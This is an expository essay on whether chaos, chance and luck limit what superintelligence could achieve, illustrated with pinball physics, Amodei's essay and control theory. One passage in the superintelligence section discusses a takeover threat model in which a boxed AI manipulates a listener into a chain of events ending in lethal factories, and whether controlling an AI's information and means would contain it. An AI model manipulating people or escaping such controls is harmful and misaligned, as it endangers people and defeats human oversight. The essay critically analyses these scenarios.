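# Chaos, randomness and luck as limits on what intelligence can achieve

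## The argument that unpredictability limits intelligence

Writers on artificial intelligence disagree about how much a mind gains by becoming more intelligent. Some argue that the gains run out fairly early, because much of the world is chaotic, partly random and full of luck, and no amount of reasoning will make it predictable. Others reply that a capable agent does not have to predict what it can control, avoid, insure against or redesign. The dispute matters most for forecasts about superintelligence, a machine that reasons far better than any human, but the same question arises in weather forecasting, poker and war.

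In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined a mind that knew every force in nature and the position of every body, and that could analyse all of it. He wrote that nothing would be uncertain to such a mind, and that it would see the future as clearly as the past. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) uses chaos theory to try to refute this picture of perfect intelligence. The modern history of chaos theory usually begins in 1963, when the MIT meteorologist Edward Lorenz built a model from three equations with no randomness in them. *The Real Butterfly Effect and Maggoty Apples*, in Physics Today, recounts that the model's behaviour was extremely sensitive to its starting state.

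The argument that unpredictability limits intelligence has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Getting good results requires predicting what the world will do and what one's own actions will lead to.
2. Some of the predictions that matter are impossible for any mind, however intelligent.
3. So, beyond some point, more intelligence adds little.

The computer scientist Curry Guinn makes almost the same argument in *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020). He holds that the primary function of cognition is to predict the future and plan accordingly. Since exponential gains in knowledge may produce only linear gains in foresight, he concludes that superintelligent machines may be only minimally more capable than people, if at all.

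As it stands, the argument proves too much. The blog post *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* points out that every step still holds if "superintelligence" is replaced with "humans", who plainly do plan and succeed. To reach a conclusion specific to machines, a defender has to add that people have already found most of the predictable structure in the world, leaving little for a better mind to find. That claim is hard to establish, and it must also be consistent with the scientific progress that nearly everyone expects people to keep making.

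### Chaos and the prediction horizon

Chaos, in the mathematical sense, is behaviour under fixed rules in which tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Two copies of a chaotic system that start in exactly the same state will follow the same path for ever, but if their starting states differ even slightly, they will soon be in unrelated states. The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the rate at which the gap grows, so a starting error δ becomes roughly δ·e^(λt) after a time t.

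Suppose that a forecaster measures the starting state with an error δ, and that the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches Δ. Setting δ·e^(λt) equal to Δ and solving for t gives the prediction horizon T, which is how far ahead the forecast still beats a simple baseline such as the long-run average:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

The forecast horizon grows only logarithmically as the initial error δ shrinks. Dividing δ by 1,000 adds ln(1,000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ, to the horizon, however long it was to begin with. If errors double every day, a thousandfold better measurement adds about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024, and another thousandfold improvement adds only ten more. Faster computers face the same limit, since they lengthen the forecast only by removing some of the error that comes from imperfect calculation. Halving the exponent λ, by contrast, doubles the horizon,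 so an agent that can make a system less chaotic, or move to a calmer part of it, can gain far more than one that buys better instruments.

Guinn worked through a toy case in which an object's position each second is the square of its previous position, minus 1.9. With a starting error of one angstrom (a ten-billionth of a metre, about the size of an atom), his forecast held for 49 seconds before it was off by more than half. Measuring a million times more accurately extended that to 74 seconds. Those figures imply a λ of about 0.55 per second, so each thousandfold improvement in accuracy adds about 12 seconds. He also tried an error near the Planck length, about 10^25 times smaller than an angstrom, which he takes as the limit for any measurement in this universe. The forecast then lasted 3.14 times as long as it had with an error of one angstrom. For an instance of the three-body problem,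 which asks how three masses move under one another's gravity, the same improvement extended the forecast from 1,865 seconds to 10,394.

How much chaos limits prediction in practice depends on the size of λ, which varies enormously between systems. A proof that a system is chaotic therefore settles very little without an estimate of λ. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), by the research group AI Impacts, gives two examples. Chaos in networks of neurons typically has a Lyapunov time (1/λ, the time in which an error grows about 2.7-fold) of less than a second. The slow churning of the Earth's mantle may also be chaotic, but its Lyapunov time is probably at least 100,000 years, so chaos there puts no practical limit on human forecasts.

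### A coin that lands heads 60% of the time

Chance, like chaos, is a source of unpredictability. A biased coin is the easiest way to see how chance affects the value of intelligence.

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time and callers know nothing else about the throw, the best policy is to call heads every time, which is right 60% of the time. Even a superintelligence with the same information could not do better. This 60% is the task's skill ceiling, the best average result that any agent could reach under its rules. The remaining 40% is irreducible error, the error left to the best possible forecaster with the information available.

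Better reasoning can improve results up to the ceiling. A caller who tries to match the coin, calling heads on 60% of throws and tails on the other 40%, is right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 plus 0.4 × 0.4). Always calling heads raises that by eight percentage points, to 60%, and further reasoning can't improve on it. The benefit of intelligence is how much results improve when the agent reasons better and everything else stays the same.

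A caller who does not know the coin's bias has epistemic uncertainty, which more knowledge would remove, and a few hundred practice throws would remove most of it. Once the bias is known, the remaining uncertainty about the next throw is aleatoric, meaning that more knowledge of the coin would not reduce it. The same uncertainty can be aleatoric for one observer and epistemic for another. One participant in the online discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, a companion to Heninger and Johnson's essay, remarks that a robot with a high-speed camera may be able to call a toss that is pure chance to a human onlooker. Whether any uncertainty is aleatoric for every possible mind is a question for physics. The Conversation's *Will AI Take Over?* bases its limit on quantum theory, but allows that if hidden variables underlie quantum events, a sufficiently advanced intelligence might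 uncover them and find the universe predictable.

Finally, variance is how widely results scatter around their average, usually measured by the standard deviation. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, someone who calls heads on 100 throws will be right 60 times on average, with a standard deviation of about five. A good caller will therefore quite often score around 55, and a poor one may match that by luck. Over many more throws, the scatter shrinks relative to the average, so skill becomes easier to see.

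### Three caps that writers often run together

The coin example also helps clarify an ambiguity in the argument. "Unpredictability limits intelligence" can mean that unpredictability limits how well an agent can predict, what it can achieve, or how much advantage it can have over its rivals. These are separate claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, no one can expect to call its throws with more than 60% accuracy, but that does not mean results have a comparable cap. A caller who bets £1 on heads at even odds a thousand times makes an average profit of £200, with a standard deviation of about £31. The caller is therefore almost certain to finish ahead, despite being unable to say how any single throw will land. If the rules allow it, the caller can do better still by placing the coin on the table heads up.

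The ceiling on performance limits a player's advantage over a rival only when both are already close to it. A bettor who knows a coin's bias profits if the person offering the bets thinks the coin is fair, but if both know the bias, the odds will reflect it and neither profits. AI Impacts sorts tasks in a similar way. In noughts and crosses, people already play almost perfectly, so there is almost no room to do better. Chess has plenty of room, and machines have been ahead of the best humans since 1997. AI Impacts thinks no player can plan their next move in pinball once the ball has bounced more than a few times, and its *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* puts the limit on forecasting the ball at 12 bounces.

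Guinn's paper shows how easily the argument's different claims can be confused. To test whether deeper thought helps outside chaotic systems, he had the chess program Stockfish choose moves in 100 mid-game positions at different search depths. Once it was examining about half a million positions (2 to the power 19), doubling the search changed its choice of move only about 5% of the time. He interprets this as diminishing returns. But he judged moves by Stockfish's own deepest search, so the test could not detect moves that Stockfish misjudges at every depth, and Guinn himself reports that AlphaZero, a neural-network program, decisively beat Stockfish in a thousand-game match. He also concedes that a player who finds a better move only 5% of the time, and never a worse one, will win 60% to 70% of games, and that a trading program able to see five seconds further ahead than its competitors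 can dominate a market. These concessions considerably weaken his conclusion, because a small gain in foresight can produce a large gain in outcomes against a competitor.

A participant in the pinball discussion makes the same point with the board game Go, observing that DeepMind's program MuZero often cannot tell with certainty who will win when it watches professionals play, but still learned to play better than any human.

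Other researchers have argued for different limits. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to do little better than trained people at forecasting political events. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that a machine's advantage over people shrinks as goals become longer-term.

### Amodei on the marginal returns to intelligence

Some people who expect a great deal from AI accept part of the argument. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei (2024) asks what would happen in the five to ten years after AI systems begin to outperform Nobel laureates in most fields and run in millions of copies. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops AI, so he has a commercial interest in the answer. He rejects both the idea that such systems would transform the world within days and the idea that they would add very little.

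His framework comes from economics. An air force needs planes and pilots, and hiring more pilots does little for an air force that has run out of planes. Amodei proposes to treat intelligence as one such input and to ask about its marginal returns, meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task and on what timescale. He offers, as a guess, five factors that limit intelligence or complement it:

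- The speed of the outside world. Cells grow and animals age at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another in sequence.
- The need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories and too little accelerator data to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that superintelligence would help them much, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.
- Intrinsic complexity, which is where chaos comes in.
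- Constraints from humans, such as laws, habits and the requirements of clinical trials.
- Physical laws, including the speed of light and the minimum energy that computation uses.

His claim about complexity is narrow. He argues that, in the general case, even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system such as the three-body problem only marginally further ahead than today's people and computers. He explains in a footnote that errors compound exponentially, so an enormous increase in computing power extends the forecast only a little, and measurement error may cut the gain further. This is the same relationship that the horizon formula describes. Chaos is one of his five obstacles, and the other four have nothing to do with whether the future is predictable in principle.

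Amodei also thinks that other factors hold intelligence back at first, but that it gets around more and more of them over time, except for physical laws. A mind may overcome a limit that is hard this year if it has a decade to work on it, for example by inventing a laboratory method that replaces animal experiments or building an instrument that collects the missing data.

Biology is his main example, and its complexity makes it a good test. He estimates that perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a tool or technique such as a new kind of microscope or a way of editing genes, drives more than half of the progress in the field. Such tools reduce the need for prediction. A researcher who can change one gene at will, for example, does not need a full forecast of what the cell would otherwise have done. He thinks that more talented researchers could raise the rate of these discoveries tenfold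 or more. His evidence is that the same few people make them repeatedly, and that many could have been made years earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took about another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. This evidence is suggestive, but repeated success might also reflect better laboratories and easier funding, and a discovery can seem more obvious in hindsight than it was.

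A commenter on *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion thread about the essay, complained that the essay gives no reason to think AI would stop at roughly the level of the best humans. Another pointed to a footnote in which Amodei says AI will probably keep improving itself, but with less effect than one might imagine because of diminishing returns. That answers the complaint, but if AI keeps getting smarter, his moderate forecast depends entirely on the five limiting factors and on how quickly a much smarter machine could get around them.

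### Superintelligence without omniscience

Heninger and Johnson, writing for AI Impacts, go further than Amodei on chaos, though not as far as Guinn. They define superintelligence as a mind with as much cognitive ability, memory and computing power as one likes, limited only by the laws of physics, and argue that even this mind would meet low ceilings in some domains that people care about. Some small error always remains, because instruments have finite precision, theories are reliable only where people have tested them, calculations round off, and no system is perfectly isolated. Even without these errors, there would still be quantum uncertainty, which chaos can amplify to visible size in a surprisingly short time. They infer that proving a system is chaotic also proves that intelligence has diminishing returns there.

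They qualify the inference, and say that many tasks leave ample room to improve on human performance. People can still reliably predict the statistics of the motion in simple chaotic systems, and a superintelligence might do so better. But the statistics may also drift unpredictably, or a system may settle into quite different patterns of behaviour depending on how it starts, and then even the averages can't be predicted.

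The argument matters most when applied to human beings. If chaos makes some of what a brain does unpredictable, a machine would find it harder to work out what to say to a person in order to control them. AI Impacts uses this point against stories in which a machine locked in a box says something that slightly alters its listener's tone of voice in a later conversation, starting a long chain of events that ends in factories able to kill everyone. No intelligence could plan that chain, because something chaotic would intervene along the way. The objection is sound, though AI Impacts admits that few people base their worries on such stories. There is little evidence about manipulation in general. The group thinks the ceiling on persuasion may be fairly low, but had not made the obvious check of the most that human brainwashers have achieved. Human manipulators succeed without simulating their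 victims' neurons. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* was also discussed on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, and one reader there replied that people manipulate one another all the time without being superintelligent.

Another reply in that discussion disputes the premise that good results require prediction. The commenter wrote that a good planner would not try to forecast the unforecastable, but would produce plans that do not depend on it. People already do this with the weather, improving forecasts while also developing ways to handle whatever weather comes. This seems right where such a plan exists. Sometimes none does, because the result depends directly on the unpredictable event, as when someone has to bet today on an election two years away.

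A further objection is that the essay confuses being omniscient with being far more capable than humanity, since a mind could fall well short of the first and still achieve the second. The commenter gives the example of an AI equivalent to ten trillion unusually able and conscientious people, all cooperating and each thinking at a hundred times human speed. Chaos theory does not rule out such an AI, which could outperform every existing institution without knowing next month's weather.

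A commenter in the companion discussion of pinball gave the shortest version of this reply, which is that an AI only needs to beat humans, not physics. The commenter argued that the best human pinball player, if freed from tiredness and distraction and given more precise timing, would win almost every competition, even though the ball would be just as chaotic. This reply addresses the cap on advantage but not the cap on prediction, so both sides can be right about the physics and still disagree about the danger.

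The other party to that exchange had a better argument than chaos. An infinitely intelligent Go player, he wrote, would still lose to an average human who started with enough extra stones. A lack of information and of means to act can hold a mind back, and he concluded that people could control powerful AI by controlling how much of each it gets. The commenter who had talked of beating humans did not dispute the principle, but replied that people who see no danger are giving the machines as many stones as they can.

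## Pinball and the limit on predicting a bouncing ball

Pinball is a good first case because its rules are simple enough to work out the prediction horizon by hand and people have had decades to get good at it. The limit of 12 bounces comes from Jeffrey Heninger's essay *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, which AI Impacts published in March 2023. His geometry needs little more than school trigonometry, but its implications for how well anyone can play are much less clear.

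### Twelve bounces

Heninger simplifies pinball to just the top of the table. Three round disks of radius R stand at the corners of an equilateral triangle, with a gap of L between any two. The table is flat and frictionless, the ball keeps its speed at every bounce, and the aim is to keep it bouncing among the disks for as long as possible. Physicists often use this game to explain chaos, and the graduate textbook ChaosBook opens with it.

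To see how an error grows, follow two balls towards the same disk along parallel paths, a tiny distance db apart.

1. If the first ball carried straight on, it would pass the centre of the disk at some distance b. It therefore touches the disk at an angle θ from the head-on point, where b = R sin θ.
2. The second ball touches the disk at a slightly different angle. The difference, dθ, satisfies db = R cos θ dθ.
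3. A ball leaves a surface at the same angle at which it arrived, so moving the point of contact by dθ turns the outgoing path by 2dθ.
4. The balls then travel at least a distance L before they reach another disk, and by that time they are at least 2L dθ apart. Substituting for dθ from step 2 gives a new gap of at least (2L/R) × db / cos θ. Since cos θ is never more than 1, each bounce multiplies the gap by at least 2L/R.

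Each bounce multiplies the error by at least 2L/R, so after N bounces the error is at least (2L/R)^N times its starting size. Heninger uses a radius R of 2 cm and a gap L of 5 cm, which makes the multiplier 5. An error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ m, then grows to at least 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if one ball hits a disk dead centre, the other misses it.

A multiplier of 5 per bounce corresponds to a Lyapunov exponent of ln 5, or about 1.6 per bounce. Sonnenschein (2026), in *Statistical Characterization of Erratic and Chaotic Processes through Their Extrema I. Thermodynamics*, gives the same expression, ln(2L/R), as an approximation for the three-disk system. Each tenfold gain in precision therefore buys ln 10 / ln 5, or about 1.4 extra bounces. With Heninger's dimensions, the horizon depends on the starting error as follows:

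| Error at launch | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 mm | 1.9 |
| 0.1 mm | 3.3 |
| 1 micrometre | 6.2 |
| 1 nanometre | 10.4 |
| 0.1 nanometre (an atom) | 11.9 |

Improving accuracy a millionfold, from a tenth of a millimetre to the width of an atom, adds fewer than nine bounces. Heninger suggests that a superintelligence might out-predict people after eight bounces if it designed better cameras or machined the parts more precisely. This overestimates people, since predicting eight bounces already requires a launch accurate to about 50 nanometres. The superintelligence could still do much better in relative terms, because the 12 bounces that atomic accuracy allows are more than three times what an accuracy of a tenth of a millimetre allows.

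The true horizon in this game is somewhat shorter than 12 bounces, because Heninger tracks only the sideways gap between the two balls. He ignores the angle between their paths after the first bounce, which he notes would make prediction harder. For a ball going back and forth between two disks, including the angle raises the multiplier from 5 to about 6.9 and shortens the horizon to about ten bounces. Real bumpers also change the ball's speed. *Chaotic scattering from pinball machine like systems* (1999) models a ball whose speed changes with every collision, and that system is chaotic too.

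Some launches are easy to predict. Bianchi, Firrotta and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-dimensional chaos I*, simulated the three-disk game and plotted the ball's exit direction against its launch angle. The plot is smooth where the ball escapes after hitting a disk or two. Between the smooth parts are erratic regions, where the ball bounces many times and changing the launch angle by less than 10⁻⁷ sends it in a different direction. Magnifying an erratic region shows more smooth and erratic regions, and this pattern repeats at every scale. The launches that keep the ball in play longest, which a player of Heninger's game wants, are therefore the ones nobody can predict.

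The best shot is known, though. ChaosBook points out that a ball launched exactly along the line joining the centres of two disks would bounce between them for ever. The path is unstable, so any error in aim grows until the ball escapes. A mediocre player and a superintelligence would aim for the same shot, and whichever had the better instruments would win.

### Why quantum mechanics does not rescue the forecast

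Heninger stops at the size of an atom because, he argues, Heisenberg's uncertainty principle makes it impossible to place the ball more precisely without making its velocity less certain. He applies the principle at the wrong scale. For a pinball weighing about 80 grams and crossing the gap at about a metre per second, the trade-off becomes a problem only at around 10⁻¹⁷ m. If the uncertainty principle were the only obstacle, the forecast would last about 22 bounces. The width of an atom is still a sensible place to stop, because the balls and disks are made of atoms, so their surfaces are rough at that scale and heat keeps the atoms moving.

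Correcting this changes the number but not the overall argument, since ten million times more precision makes only ten more bounces predictable. ChaosBook derives the limit from finite precision alone, without relying on quantum theory.

Heninger also considers whether treating the whole problem quantum-mechanically would improve the forecast. In an appendix he replaces the ball with a wave packet, a small region in which the ball is likely to be, and makes it as compact as the uncertainty principle allows. The packet's centre follows the path that ordinary mechanics predicts. Each reflection off a curved disk spreads the packet, just as it separates two neighbouring balls, and the packet's width grows at the classical Lyapunov rate. He estimates that the packet is several centimetres wide after 12 bounces and covers the whole machine within another one or two.

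At that point the quantum calculation gives some probability of finding the ball almost anywhere. An observer will see it in one particular place, and the calculation doesn't determine which. Heninger doubts that even a superintelligence could solve that problem. He admits that he had trouble finding a published proof that the packet widens at the classical rate, although he and others who know chaos theory consider this obvious. He cites a paper on controlling quantum chaos as an example of the claim's use.

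Bianchi and colleagues also examined the quantum version of the game, which has an exact solution. The probability that a particle leaves in a given direction itself varies erratically with the angles involved. They were surprised to find that when the three disks are identical and evenly spaced, one standard statistical test for quantum chaos comes out negative, even though the classical game is chaotic. The test comes out positive when the arrangement is asymmetric and the particle's wavelength is short enough, but neither result helps to locate a particular ball.

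For the classical game, ChaosBook recommends giving up on individual paths and calculating averages such as the escape rate, which is how quickly balls launched at random leave the disks. Someone who can't predict where one ball will be after 20 bounces can still estimate what fraction of a thousand balls will remain among the disks, which is all a casino or an insurer would need.

### From prediction to performance

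Heninger ends *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* by arguing that if a player can't predict what will happen, "you cannot plan a strategy that allows you to perform consistently ...". This is true in his simplified game, where the player acts only at launch and the score is the number of bounces. The precision of the launch therefore limits the score a player can reach through skill, and any bounces beyond the first dozen or so are luck.

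He then argues, less convincingly, that a real game of pinball is at least as hard to predict as the simplified one because it is more complicated. That is probably right among the bumpers, but a real table also has parts that shrink errors. Balls that enter a ramp on slightly different paths leave it at nearly the same place. A raised flipper shrinks errors even more, because letting the ball roll to a stop against it removes all the uncertainty that built up on the way down. The player then shoots from a nearly known position and needs to predict the ball's path only as far as the next ramp, which may involve no bounces off disks. The 12-bounce limit applies to a ball that someone launches once and then leaves alone.

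Heninger explains that professional pinball players score by catching the ball on a flipper, then aiming it at a ramp that is worth a lot of points and sends the ball back to the flippers. They keep it away from the parts of the table where its motion is chaotic. He calls this a pretty boring game, and guesses that designers make some ramps release extra balls to bring the chaos back.

The essayist Gwern Branwen considers this admission fatal to the argument. In a long online reply, he accepted the mathematics but argued that it doesn't support the conclusion about skill, because the calculation describes a system with no player and so doesn't set a ceiling on anyone's score, human or machine. He asked whether a horizon of 13 bounces, or 120, or 1,200, would have proved that there was no limit. If any number would have led to the same conclusion, he argued, the number was irrelevant. And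 if professionals score heavily by playing a boring game, then high scores are possible.

Branwen's positive case is that an able player has several ways to avoid needing the forecast:

- Avoid the chaos. He imagines an agent with two options, one leading into a completely unpredictable environment and the other paying the maximum reward at once. The best policy is always to take the reward, and the agent never needs to learn anything about the environment it turned down.
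- Control the ball. A player who can act often and quickly can manage with poor forecasts and small corrections, an idea that engineers also use to hold fusion plasma in place.
- Cheat. Someone who badly needed a high score could hire a professional, steer the ball with magnets, open the back of the machine and switch it to operator mode, reprogram it, or fake a photograph of the scoreboard. Chaos theory rules out none of these.

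Branwen is right on the main point. The calculation limits how far ahead a player can predict the ball's path, and a player who regains control of the ball every few seconds does not have to predict far. But his remark about the number of bounces is slightly overstated. In the simplified game that number is the score, so a horizon of 1,200 bounces would mean a much higher maximum score. The number becomes irrelevant only once the player has flippers.

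Part of Heninger's position still holds. He ends by advising readers to avoid the chaos and build skill where the world is more predictable, which is close to the first item on Branwen's list, and one participant in the discussion disagreed only with the essay's emphasis. His limit also still applies when a player gets one shot with no chance to correct it, or when the rules force the ball back among the bumpers and someone enforces them to prevent cheating.

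### How long players and machines keep a ball alive

If control matters more than foresight, the time a ball stays in play should depend heavily on what the player can do to it. The best measurements come from *Pinball* (Metcalf, 2011), a master's thesis at the University of Alberta. Adam Metcalf put a camera above a *Lord of the Rings* pinball machine and wrote software to track the ball and work the flippers. The program was crude. It fired a flipper whenever it calculated that the flipper would hit the ball, without aiming the shot. Metcalf timed 26 balls in each trial and was himself the human player, a novice.

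| Player | Average time per ball (seconds) | Standard deviation (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody touching the flippers | 9.6 | 3.0 |
| Program with its camera slowed to 40 frames a second | 25.1 | 17.7 |
| Program at full speed, two trials | 30.5 and 30.6 | 19.0 and 21.0 |
| Novice human, practice trial | 26.7 | 21.8 |
| Novice human, test trial | 42.0 | 26.2 |

Even the crude program kept the ball alive for about three times as long as no play at all, without forecasting any bounces beyond the next contact, on a table that was just as chaotic throughout. The wide scatter shows how much luck remained. Over the full trial, the difference between Metcalf and the full-speed program was not statistically significant, but he did significantly better than the program in his first 13 balls, before he began to tire.

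He did so with far slower reactions than the program, which needed at most about 24 milliseconds to respond. Metcalf cites an average of 215 milliseconds for people reacting to something they see. He thinks human players make up for this by anticipating where the ball will be and timing their shots in advance. Prediction therefore matters in pinball, but only over a fraction of a second.

Metcalf had to take away some of the player's control before chance could have much effect on the result. He programmed the machine to drop a flipper after half a second, to stop players from "cradling the ball forever". Cradling means trapping the ball on a raised flipper, and without the rule anyone who learned the trick could have kept the ball in play as long as they liked, spoiling the measurement.

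He also tested aim. Starting from a cradled ball, the machine hit its chosen target in 25 of 50 attempts, and Metcalf hit his in 18 of 50. The machine did best on two targets, hitting each seven times out of ten. These misses have little to do with atoms. Metcalf mentions that the coils driving the flippers get stronger or weaker with temperature, and that a flipper may fire a few milliseconds late. Better engineering could remove much of that error, so a capable designer could improve the machine a lot before reaching any limit set by chaos.

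Evidence about experts is thinner. Branwen has claimed that professionals can play for days without losing a ball and stop mainly because of fatigue. The longest documented session does not quite show this, because it measures endurance. Guinness World Records' *Longest marathon playing pinball* credits Andrew Robishaw with 62 hours and 21 minutes in Florida in September 2023. In an interview with Kineticist, *Drew Robishaw Broke the Pinball Playing Record at 48 Hours*, Robishaw explains that he set the machine to ten balls a game and usually earned extra balls as well. He played many games, lost many balls, and reached the machine's final stage only once.

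The interview does support the part of the claim about fatigue. Robishaw stopped because he had begun to black out for seconds at a time. He had chosen a machine he knew well so he could make the shots that lock the ball in place and eat while it was held. He also mentions watching Eric Stone, a multiple world champion, spend "countless hours" on a single game. This is the closest evidence here that an expert can play almost indefinitely, but it is an anecdote about a whole game, which includes several balls.

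Tests with machines have not settled the question either. *PinBot*, a program that learned to play by trial and error, has played only in simulation. Its developers compared it with a human, a random player and no player, over ten runs each. Metcalf did not build a program with better planning, but he expected that one would outlast people because it would not tire, and that seems likely.

### How much regularity is left to find

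Heninger anticipates the objection that his argument seems to rule out skill at pinball, though some people are much better at it than others. He answers that good players stay in the predictable parts of the table. This works for pinball, but it creates a problem for the larger argument about superintelligence. If people can do well by finding the predictable parts of a chaotic world, a better mind might find more of them.

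*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* argues that chaos did not stop people either, and that objection applies here. To defend the claim that chaos sets a low ceiling on what intelligence can achieve, someone would have to show that people have already found most of the regularity there is, and that there is no way to go around a chaotic system or alter it. Without such an argument, we can only guess how much usable regularity remains, and according to the post there is no principled reason to guess "not much". The objection removes a reason to expect a low ceiling, but the post doesn't estimate how high the ceiling is.

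The history of pinball shows how such a guess can go wrong. Metcalf recounts that early players launched the ball with a plunger and then mostly watched. Someone who had done Heninger's calculation in 1946 could reasonably have concluded that no amount of intelligence would make anyone much good at the game. In 1947 *Humpty Dumpty* introduced player-controlled flippers, which in Metcalf's view turned pinball into a game of skill. Players then discovered how to cradle the ball, pass it between flippers, and nudge the table. The ball was as chaotic as before, and the new regularity came from the change to the machine.

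The remaining gains in pinball as it is now may be modest. If the best players can already repeat a safe shot until they are exhausted, a smarter player has little left to discover on that table and would win mainly through stamina and steadier aim. This skill ceiling comes more from decades of human practice than from the 12 bounces. Designers can also lower it. They have built machines that lock the flippers when a player shakes the table too hard, and a rule like Metcalf's half-second limit would also stop players from cradling the ball.

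## Controlling unstable systems without long forecasts

Catching a pinball on a flipper is a simple case of feedback control, which means measuring a system repeatedly and correcting it each time. The same approach works on many chaotic systems, often with tiny corrections and a forecast only one step ahead. Feedback control also has limits, some of which control theorists can calculate exactly.

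### Staying on an orbit that already exists

Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, set out the best-known method. A chaotic system typically contains infinitely many repeating motions, or periodic orbits, all of them unstable, like the ball's path back and forth between two pinball disks. The method keeps the system on such an orbit:

1. Record the system as it runs and pick out some of its short repeating orbits. This doesn't require the equations of motion, since a long record of one measured quantity can be enough.
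2. Choose the orbit that gives the best performance.
3. Wait until the system comes close to that orbit, which a chaotic system eventually does by itself.
4. Change an adjustable setting slightly, so that the next step brings the system back towards the orbit.
5. Measure again and repeat.

The logistic map, a one-line formula that biologists use as a toy model of a population, shows how small the corrections can be. Each value x leads to the next by the rule x → rx(1−x). At r = 3.8 the map is chaotic, and x wanders between about 0.18 and 0.95. Its simplest repeating orbit is a single point that maps to itself, x = 1 − 1/r, or about 0.737. Close to that point, the following approximation holds:

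next deviation ≈ −1.8 × (present deviation) + 0.194 × (change in r)

The first number is the slope of the curve at the fixed point, 2 − r, so a deviation there grows 1.8-fold per step and changes sign each time. The second is x(1−x) at the fixed point. To make the next deviation zero, the controller changes r by about 9.3 times the present deviation. If x is 0.01 too high, the controller raises r by about 0.093, or 2.4%.

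Because the approximation is inexact, x then lands about 0.0008 below the target. Lowering r by 0.008 at the next step shrinks the error to about 0.000006. Without control, the original deviation of 0.01 would have grown to roughly 0.19 within five steps. The controller never predicts more than one step ahead, and the uncontrolled system remains as unpredictable as before.

Control with small nudges can't begin until x comes close to the target. If r can change by no more than 0.093, one correction cancels the error only when x is within 0.01 of the target. If x spent equal time in all parts of its range, it would enter that band about once every 40 steps. Limiting nudges to a tenth of that size would make the band a tenth as wide and the wait ten times as long. Ott and colleagues derived a similar rule for the Hénon map, a two-dimensional system, and checked it by simulating 128 random starts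 for each size of nudge. Their formula implies that nudges a tenth as large lengthen the average wait about fifteenfold. The simulations broadly agreed, with noticeable scatter.

Random disturbances can push the system beyond the reach of control only if they are larger than the band. After one of these rare disturbances, the system moves chaotically until it comes back. In two noisy simulations of 1,500 steps each, the system stayed near the target apart from occasional bursts, which were less frequent when there was less noise.

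Ott and colleagues go on to argue that chaos can be a great advantage. Small nudges can only slightly change a machine that has settled into a stable rhythm, but they can steer a chaotic one into many different motions. Ott's 2006 encyclopaedia article, also titled *Controlling Chaos*, gives the example of a chemical reactor whose output fluctuates chaotically. Under suitable conditions, its average output is a weighted average of its outputs on different periodic orbits, so some of those orbits must yield more than the chaotic motion does. The best orbit is usually a short one, which makes it easier to find.

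The method also works outside simulations. In 1990 experimenters held a chaotic mechanical system on either of two repeating motions and switched between them at will, without equations for how it moved. Ott also lists successful experiments with lasers, heart tissue and chemical reactions.

### How much a controller has to measure

Control requires a steady supply of information, but not a long forecast. Suppose a controller knows a pinball's position only to within some interval, and errors grow fivefold with each bounce, as Heninger estimated. With R bits from a measurement, the controller can narrow the position to one of 2^R equal parts of the widened interval. To keep the uncertainty from growing, 2^R must be at least 5, so the controller needs at least log₂5, or about 2.3, bits per bounce.

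This is the idea behind the data-rate theorem, which Girish Nair and Robin Evans, Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter, and others proved in several versions. To stabilise a linear system, a controller must receive more bits per step than log₂ of the factor by which errors grow each step. If errors grow in several independent directions, it must receive more than the sum of the logarithms for those directions. At the logistic map's fixed point, the minimum is only about 0.85 bits per step.

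A passive forecaster of Heninger's game needs all of the information at the start. Predicting 12 bounces at 2.3 bits each takes about 28 bits, so the launch has to be accurate to the width of an atom. A controller able to push the ball after every bounce could gather the same information gradually, with a crude measurement of two or three bits each time, and could continue for a million bounces without ever needing atomic precision. Because the number of bits is the logarithm of the precision, each extra bounce multiplies the launch precision a forecaster needs by about five but requires the controller to gather only another 2.3 bits.

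Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, give a more general bound. They measure disorder by entropy, the number of bits needed to specify a system's state, and compare a controller that acts blindly with one that looks first:

greatest reduction in entropy with feedback ≤ greatest reduction without it + bits of information gathered

Each bit that a controller measures lets it remove at most one more bit of disorder than it could without measuring. Suppose a coin under a cup is equally likely to be heads or tails, and the controller can only leave it or turn it over. If the controller acts without looking, the coin is still equally likely to be either. Looking gives it one bit of information, and by turning the coin over if it shows tails, it removes one bit of disorder. But if the controller can place the coin heads up, it doesn't need to look.

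The result limits what a controller can do with a given amount of information, however intelligent it is. Touchette and Lloyd applied it to the method of Ott and colleagues on the logistic map, in the case where every available setting leaves the map chaotic. A controller that doesn't measure the system then can't reduce the disorder, and can at best choose the setting that spreads errors most slowly. To hold the system in place, a controller must gather information at least as fast as that setting destroys it. They add that the real method needs somewhat more, because not every correction can use the best setting.

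### Unreliable actuators

A controller also needs its actions to have reliable effects. Athans, Ku and Gershwin (1977), in *The uncertainty threshold principle*, showed with a simple example that when uncertainty about a system's parameters exceeds a certain threshold, there is no optimal way to control it indefinitely. Ranade and Sahai (2017), in *Control Capacity*, give a version in which only the actuator, the device that applies the control, is unreliable.

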